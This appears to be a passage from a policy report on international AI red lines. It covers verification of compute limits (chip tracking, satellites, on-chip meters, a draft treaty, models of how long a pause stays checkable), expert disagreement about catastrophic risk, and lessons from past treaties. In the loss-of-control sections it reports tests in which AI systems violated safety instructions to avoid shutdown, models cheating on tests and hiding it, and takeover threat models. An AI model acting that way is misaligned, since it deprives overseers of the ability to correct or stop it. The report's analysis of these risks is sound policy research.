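| Devices in chips | What each chip computes | Old chips and chips from untrusted makers | Potentially everything on the chip | Years away |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Hidden projects at any stage | Small, loyal teams | Company and state secrets | Ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
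| National intelligence | Hidden projects at any stage | Well-protected projects | The accuser's own sources | In use |

### Finding the chips

A register of AI chips would begin by recording them at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could therefore track nearly every new AI chip. China's growing chip industry may make this harder, since outsiders would need Chinese cooperation to count its output.

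Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Timing works only if the chip can prove its identity, because otherwise a decoy could answer in its place. Timing also does not show what the chip is computing.

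Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, but smaller ones are harder to identify. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and is usually a small building with cooling equipment that looks out of place on it. A site with 1,000 has cooling units that look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

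This is a single small study, and intelligence agencies are probably better at finding sites, but a government can also make a site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records help narrow the search for AI training sites. AI training uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other facilities as AI training. Without that error rate, governments can use power records to choose sites for inspection but not to accuse anyone.

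### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from running finished models. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Researchers have used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer who disguises training.

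A stricter method requires the developer to declare a training run in full, after which inspectors rerun parts of it. If their results match the saved versions of the model, the declaration is probably true. Inspectors also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, because a developer might declare one run accurately and leave out another. To rerun the work, they need the developer's code and data on computers that both sides trust. An American company and its government would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to that code or data.

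Devices beside the chips could reduce this problem by recording evidence without showing people the contents. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a group of chips and the outside world instead of monitoring every chip. This would produce raw evidence for later checks on declared sites but does not address undeclared ones.

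The most thorough option is to build the meter into the chip. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, all counting down an allowance of authorised computing and together taking up less than 1% of an H100. Existing chips already have counters that record operations, but these are designed to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chipmakers had started on the day the Global Call was launched, the system would have been ready in 2031 at the earliest.

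Ansari rated twenty hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, including meters in chips and cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both views can be right, because checks that work on a company under domestic law may not work on a rival state with its own intelligence service. Ansari suggests that devices should reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, the same standard that international nuclear inspectors use.

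Bans on research or behaviour need more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan all user prompts and model responses for signs of forbidden research. This would threaten privacy and work only on monitored chips, so researchers at a small secret data centre could still improve training methods and use the results themselves.

### People, and how weak checks add up

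Hidden projects need staff, and some staff may reveal the project. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews don't depend on new technology, so governments could start them soon. They work best when many people know about a violation and some of them fear its consequences, so a state can make them less effective by picking a small, loyal team. Intelligence agencies can also look for hidden projects, but a government that publishes their evidence may reveal how they collected it.

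Baker and colleagues recommend combining six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, two kinds of device beside them, whistle-blowers, interviews and intelligence. A simple formula shows why. If each of n checks has a chance q of catching a violation, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten independent checks each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

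The formula fails if the same trick can defeat several checks. Suppose a government has an even chance of hiding its project so well that every check fails, and that otherwise each check has a 40% chance of success. The average for each check is still 20%, but the chance of detection is only

½ × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 50%

and no number of extra checks of this kind can raise it above 50%. Ten inspections of declared sites are a case in point, since none of them would find an undeclared one. It is better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as satellites and whistle-blowers.

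More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant country, ten independent checks will produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. Governments would need a way to resolve such cases without giving up secrets or abandoning the agreement.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed published scheme is a November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

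Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. It would submit a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would have continuous access to the facilities, aided by cameras and power measurements. If they could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule makes the scheme less dependent on technology that does not exist yet, but it places a heavy burden on owners.

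Under the draft agreement, a country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each request by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Still, a refusal would itself look suspicious, and both countries would continue to use their own intelligence services.

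The low limit on training also makes violations hard to detect. By the drafters' figures, 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 117 days. That many chips can fit in a shipping container, so a country could break the ban at a site that satellites cannot distinguish from an ordinary building. Other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it, and 100,000 would need about four months. Breaking the higher limit quickly would therefore require a very large site, which is much easier to find.

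A higher limit is easier to verify but allows more powerful models, and better training methods make any fixed limit less protective each year. The drafters therefore restrict research too. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. This monitoring seems feasible for existing companies, but it is much less likely to catch a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

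### How long restraint stays checkable

A pause in AI development could become harder to police over time even if everyone complied. The economist Li Gan describes the problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Suppose two countries stop improving their models but continue to add chips. If the lagging country later resumes development in secret, it will have more computing power than when the pause began and will catch up sooner. The other country then has less time to notice and respond.

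In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind the leader and compute doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later.

The next step is to work out how good the monitoring has to be. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other finds out in time, because the other then resumes racing. If P is the chance of being found out in time, cheating does not pay when

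P × 1 + (1 − P) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that P must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is surprisingly low, and it shows that monitoring can deter cheating without being close to perfect. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which a cautious government might not accept.

If monitoring would uncover a violation at an average rate of m times a month, and there are w months in which to respond, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This is the formula for repeated checks in continuous form. For it to reach 32%, m × w must be about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m in the same units as the payoffs, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, and the countries need a window of at least

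0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The pause could last 18.9 months, after which the window falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would not agree to one. The pause could last only 10.9 months if there were a two-month delay in responding, or if compute doubled every three months. Countries of equal ability would have even less time than in the first case. Their pause could last 12.4 months if a 12-month lead were decisive, and they could not sustain one if a six-month lead were enough.

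Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The cost of monitoring covers only money and effort. Including the danger that inspections expose secrets would shorten the pause, perhaps by a lot. Even when monitoring is good enough, it remains a stable outcome for both countries to race, because neither gains by stopping alone.

Governments could slow the rate at which verification gets harder by limiting the growth of compute as well as its use. The draft superintelligence agreement would allow this by letting its executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Red lines that don't restrict AI development, such as a ban on social scoring, don't become harder to verify when a country buys more chips.

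### Conditions for leaving

Before joining an agreement, governments will also want to know how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and ozone. None had criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their provisions on ending mostly covered a single state leaving early.

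Limits on AI development need criteria for when to lift them more than most bans do, because many of their supporters want them only until AI is safe. Finke would judge these criteria mainly by whether they track the risk, but also by whether they respect sovereignty, can be verified by the parties, and have precedents. These aims conflict. If the limits expired after ten years, everyone could verify the date, but the risk might not have fallen by then, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A consensus among experts would track the risk more closely, but governments might disagree about whether the experts had reached one, or reject the experts' priorities.

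Finke recommends keeping the limits in place for a fixed period. A new international organisation would be set up at the start of that period and, once it ended, would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. This would let governments sign before they agreed on what counts as safe, but they would have to trust a body that does not exist yet. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests conditions such as several years of success in making AI systems do what people intend. Parties would then have to verify scientific progress as well as compliance.

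Finke and the draft also differ on how much notice a departing state should give. Finke suggests four months, the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The draft requires 12 months, and the departing state would have to give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. These terms would deter countries from leaving to join a race, but they would probably also discourage some from signing the agreement. A member that finds the exit terms intolerable may also prefer cheating to leaving.

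### What happened to the ban on biological weapons

Governments can sign a ban they cannot verify, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention has no inspectors, and a party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The United States therefore risked less by signing than it would have if it had relied on the weapons being banned.

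The Soviet Union then broke the convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it expanded its secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American scientists disagreed about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

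Even without verification, the convention made biological weapons illegitimate, and most of its members appear to have obeyed it, which is a reason to sign a similar ban on AI. But it did not stop the country that worried the United States most, and other governments could not prove the violation even after people had died. Governments would accept that risk for a system they did not much want to build, but probably not for self-improving AI, where they fear that a rival could gain a decisive lead by cheating.

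### Did verification prevent an agreement?

Poor verification does not seem to be the main obstacle to an agreement, because governments have not gone furthest on the red lines that are easiest to check. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, which is almost impossible to verify. A launch system could run on a few chips inside a country's most secret network, so counting chips would not help, and no nuclear power would let a rival inspect the software. Limits on very large training runs are much easier to verify, but governments have made no progress on them.

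The nuclear promise is only political, and neither country gives up much by making it. Verification matters more when a commitment is binding and a country could gain by cheating. The pattern is therefore evidence against verification problems as the reason there is no political agreement, but weaker evidence about why there is no treaty on frontier development.

When verification holds up a treaty, negotiators usually argue about it in detail. Early in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. That summer they settled for the partial test ban, which left out underground tests and covered only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 2001, the United States rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it thought they would not catch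 violators.

Governments have had no comparable argument about AI red lines. They have hardly mentioned verification among their public reasons for refusing, and American officials have objected mainly to global governance, lost innovation and the loss of the American lead. Trump came closest to raising it when he said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", as inspections would require, but he was rejecting cooperation with China in general. Sympathetic governments treat verification as work still to do. The 32 states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call want to explore an institution that could enable it.

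The Trump administration would have opposed international control of AI even if a perfect verification method that exposed no secrets had been invented in September 2025. Better verification would therefore probably not have produced a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Verification would probably become the main obstacle if the United States and China wanted binding limits on frontier development, because neither would take the other's word and several of the best methods need years of work.

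Governments don't need a treaty to begin developing verification methods. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot projects with companies, and teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI asked for much the same. An American laboratory could test a power sensor or a network tap on its own chips without China's agreement, then publish a design for Chinese engineers to probe for weaknesses.

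## Scientific disagreement about catastrophic risk

Inspections are expensive and intrusive, so governments will accept them only to prevent something they believe is dangerous. Scientists disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Some prominent researchers think AI systems could escape human control within a few years, while others think such forecasts misjudge how technology changes the world. This disagreement could explain why governments have not agreed on red lines, but only if governments need scientists to agree before they act.

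### How experts help to produce treaties

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of experts who agree about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and roughly what governments should do. On technical issues, ministers often don't know what is in their country's interest, so they ask experts. If experts in different countries belong to the same network, they give similar advice, and the governments' positions move closer together.

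Haas developed the theory from a 1970s plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry, but came to support them after marine scientists gained influence in its government.

Shared findings narrow what a government can plausibly deny. They also give negotiators a common text, which lets them argue about how far to cut a pollutant without first arguing about whether it does harm. But scientists can't make governments act, as the coral reef experts found, and a government can choose advisers who tell it what it wants to hear.

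### What the international reports agree on

Governments have commissioned two series of reports on AI to create a shared scientific basis. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the first. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in early February, shortly before the summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The report describes how people could lose control of AI systems that evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. But it also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

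The second series comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body whose membership the United States voted against. Its forty members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. Their preliminary report of 1 July represents a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time governments have good evidence.

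UN officials hoped the panel's findings would have the effect Haas described. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News. Gill, his technology envoy, called the findings "impossible to set aside," the United Nations reported.

Members of the UN scientific panel on AI could agree partly because they claimed so little. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both accept that statement.

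In September, after an incident involving OpenAI's agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on loss of control, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief gave no probability or timing and made no recommendations. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

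Scientists find it easier to agree on what to study than on the risk itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Both sides of the dispute have reason to want such methods.

The timing also limited the panel's influence. Its report appeared five days before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, where delegates had no mandate to negotiate, and nobody was drafting a treaty that could draw on it.

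### What surveys of experts found

Surveys show that experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Nearly half of them answered a question about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) calculates the spread of their answers.

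Two newer surveys asked more specific questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel of experts about AI disasters in scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

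| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts, each rating risks within their expertise | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misaligned AI |
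| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Members of its panel of AI experts | AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern harms of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. A single very destructive cyberattack could do that much damage, whereas a catastrophe in the last row would kill more than 800 million people. Experts therefore mostly expect serious harm from AI, but disagree much more about whether it could threaten humanity as a whole.

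Experts also disagree about more than the speed of progress. Their median estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but answers to the 2023 survey ranged from zero to near-certainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the founding paper of the institute's panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts.

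Supporters of strict limits tend to describe this evidence as a sign of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, and notes that 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave a lower figure, so the survey supports the weaker claim that most researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

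Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged the 2023 survey. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that four versions of the question gave similar medians, of 5% or 10%. This shows that the wording made little difference, but not that the respondents were typical or that they know the answer, since nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

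Chatbots give a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, including these surveys. An official who asks several chatbots might conclude that the question is nearly settled.

### The dispute over loss of control

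At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

The argument for catastrophic risk begins with how developers train models. They reward a model for high scores, which it can sometimes get by deceiving the grader instead of doing the task. A more capable model will be better at this and harder to catch. If it learns to pursue goals that people would not approve of, it has a reason to avoid correction, and people might discover this only when they can no longer stop it. The first steps have good support, since researchers have observed models cheating on tests and hiding it. Experts most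 dispute the last step, from cheating to taking over.

The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks whose answers can be checked and on open-ended ones.

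This gap is a good reason to doubt that a takeover is close, because a takeover would be an extremely open-ended task. It is a weaker reason to think that a takeover won't happen, because the gap could shrink. The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies better to economic growth than to takeover. A hospital has to reorganise its work before AI makes it more productive, but a system that had escaped control could act before then. Slow adoption would still reduce the risk of takeover if it kept AI away from power grids, weapons and banks.

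The two views also lead to different policies. Someone who expects a takeover within three years wants immediate limits on development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence, which would include securing software and preparing for pandemics. A government that agrees with them has less reason to ban self-improving AI, but it could still support a ban on AI control of nuclear launch.

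### Is there more agreement on misuse?

Experts agree more about misuse because assessing it requires no assumptions about an AI system's goals. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. The UN panel, whose mandate excludes military uses, reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as one of their three main concerns.

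But only 27% of them chose it, and the survey describes "dispersion rather than consensus". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also considers the extent of the risk from chemical and biological misuse "poorly understood". There is therefore much more agreement about how AI could cause harm than about how likely that is. The survey's average estimates for weapons and cyberattacks (21%) and misaligned AI (about 17%) were quite close. With cost-effective precautions, they fell to 12% and 9%.

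If scientific disagreement were the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have gone further on misuse than on loss of control. There is little sign that they have. They have not agreed on a red line for AI assistance with biological weapons, and the shutdown mechanisms promised in the Paris Declaration address loss of control. This is only moderate evidence against scientific disagreement as the main obstacle, because the existing ban on biological weapons may have made a new one seem less urgent.

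### The Montreal Protocol came before the proof

Governments can act while scientists are still arguing, as they did with the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Estimates of the eventual loss then rose and fell. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted a loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

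In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which models had not predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, others air currents or solar activity. Negotiators left the hole out of the case for cutting CFCs because scientists could not yet explain it.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists were still flying research aircraft through the Antarctic ozone hole that month. They found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine increased, and they announced these preliminary results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, an international panel confirmed that CFCs were largely responsible for the hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out.

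Scientific consensus therefore helped to strengthen the Montreal Protocol but was not necessary to start it. Governments do sometimes accept binding limits while the science is unsettled. But the ozone experts had agreed on more than AI experts do. Most accepted that chlorine could destroy ozone and argued mainly about how much. They could also settle the cause of the ozone hole by measurement. No comparable experiment could show in advance whether people would lose control of a much more capable AI system.

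The ozone hole probably affected the talks as well. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it alarmed people enough to influence negotiators even though they had officially set it aside. It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes seemed possible, and the United States pushed for cuts.

### Climate change had the consensus without the limits

Scientists became more certain about climate change while governments' binding targets became weaker. In 1995, the UN's climate science panel said the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2021, it called that influence "unequivocal".

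Governments adopted a convention without binding emission limits in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed on binding targets for industrial countries in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified that treaty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal obligation to meet it. Its terms are looser partly because it covers many more countries. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

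Cost explains much of the difference between ozone and climate policy. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas, but almost every industry used fossil fuels. A limit on frontier AI would be costly, as climate policy is, and governments might refuse it even if every scientist agreed on the danger. A ban on AI helping people make biological weapons would cost companies little, so it is closer to the ozone case.

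### Did governments refuse because of scientific doubt?

Governments can openly give scientific doubt as a reason to refuse an agreement. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, he cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" along with economic harm and the exemption of China and India.

The Trump administration has also dismissed some AI risks as speculative, though it has objected at least as often to global governance. It accepts the danger of AI being misused for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but still rejects binding international rules for AI.

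Other governments have hardly used doubt as an argument. In the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". These shared findings made the risk harder to deny in principle two years before the Global Call, but they did not lead to limits. The United States would probably have refused even without the scientific disagreement, so that disagreement was not a necessary cause of the missing agreement.

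Doubt could still have mattered indirectly by making a race seem less dangerous. In the model of the race between two states, the choice between racing and conditional restraint depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 10%. The median answer in the 2023 survey is below 10% and the mean is above it, so the survey supports either choice. The comparison is loose because the researchers estimated the risk from AI in general, not from a race.

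A government's choice of advisers then matters a great deal. Suppose that the United States and China each picked one adviser at random from the researchers surveyed, 38% of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The chance that both would pick someone from this group is

0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

In the other 86% of cases, at least one government would hear an estimate below 10%, and if either government prefers to race, both will. Real governments don't pick advisers at random. A leader who already wants to race will probably listen to the optimists, and the wide disagreement makes them easy to find.

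Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to an expected loss of about 80 million lives. A government that took this figure literally would want strong precautions whether the true probability was 1% or 20%. If it races to develop AI anyway, it either values winning enormously or doesn't believe the estimate. Disbelief is easier when experts disagree this much and none of them can point to past successful predictions. Doubt therefore probably reduced the pressure to limit frontier development, though it matters much less for prohibitions on misuse or on AI launching nuclear weapons.

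Scientists could reduce this effect without agreeing on a probability. Both sides could specify in advance which test results or incidents would show that control was failing, and which would be reassuring. Governments could then tie red lines to those findings, much as they tightened the ozone treaty when new evidence arrived. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could include these criteria in its next annual report, which will follow its *Preliminary Report* and inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

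## The absence of a catastrophe that forces action

Ministers who distrust expert forecasts may still act after a disaster. AI had caused no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl by December 2026, which could explain why governments had not agreed on red lines. This explanation depends on disasters leading to treaties, which they do only sometimes.

### Focusing events

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for an event, such as a disaster, that draws policymakers' attention to a problem. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely separately. A focusing event can briefly bring them together, and an existing proposal may then pass.

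Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to events that are sudden, fairly rare and harmful to a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He calls these "potential" focusing events because researchers can tell only afterwards how much attention they drew.

Attention to a disaster doesn't guarantee a new law. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland (2019) adds in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that opponents of change can try to slow the debate until the alarm fades and people start to consider the costs. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single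 event is also less likely than a series of events to open the way for a new policy.

Kingdon built the theory from interviews about American health and transport policy, so applying it to treaties requires some care. For a treaty, the same event has to persuade several governments to act at once, and in a forum that works by consensus, one government that isn't persuaded can block the rest.

### What governments did after four events, and without one

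| Event | What governments adopted | Time after the event | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial nuclear test ban | 9 months | Test only underground |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | 5 months | Warn other countries |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Follow general safety principles and report on them |
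| Fukushima, March 2011 | Non-binding declaration | 3.9 years | No new legal duty |
| Covid-19, early 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Mostly general duties |
| None | Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | – | Don't use or transfer them |

A nuclear test ban was on the agenda years before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union first proposed one in May 1955, though the Arms Control Association considers the proposals of those years mostly propaganda. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva, but they still had no agreement when President Kennedy took office in 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

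Then the two leaders came close to nuclear war. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Kennedy was afterwards "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and reached agreement in only ten days by leaving out underground tests, which continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The crisis fits Kingdon's theory well because it broke a deadlock over a proposal that already existed. It was also a near miss, so a catastrophe isn't strictly necessary if both sides are frightened enough.

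### Two nuclear accidents with different results

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The accident exposed a specific failing that states could remedy at little burden to themselves, by accepting a duty to warn other countries.

On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have conventions drafted. Experts from 62 states began work on 21 July and agreed on two texts by 15 August, one on notification and one on emergency assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention needed only three states to accept it and entered into force a month later.

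Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists earlier IAEA work that the drafters could build on, including model assistance agreements from 1967, guidelines on mutual assistance from 1984, and guidelines on "reportable events" and information exchange from 1985. All of these were voluntary. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to turn what experts had already worked out into binding agreements.

Public pressure also produced concessions. Until the day before the experts finished, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of activities involving nuclear weapons. He then accepted a clause under which states "may" report accidents that the main duty doesn't cover, and said the public urgently wanted the conventions. But Italy refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope, and even five months after the worst nuclear accident in history, the nuclear powers accepted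 no binding duty to report an accident with a warhead.

Binding safety rules took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it commits them to general principles and regular peer review but not to particular technical standards.

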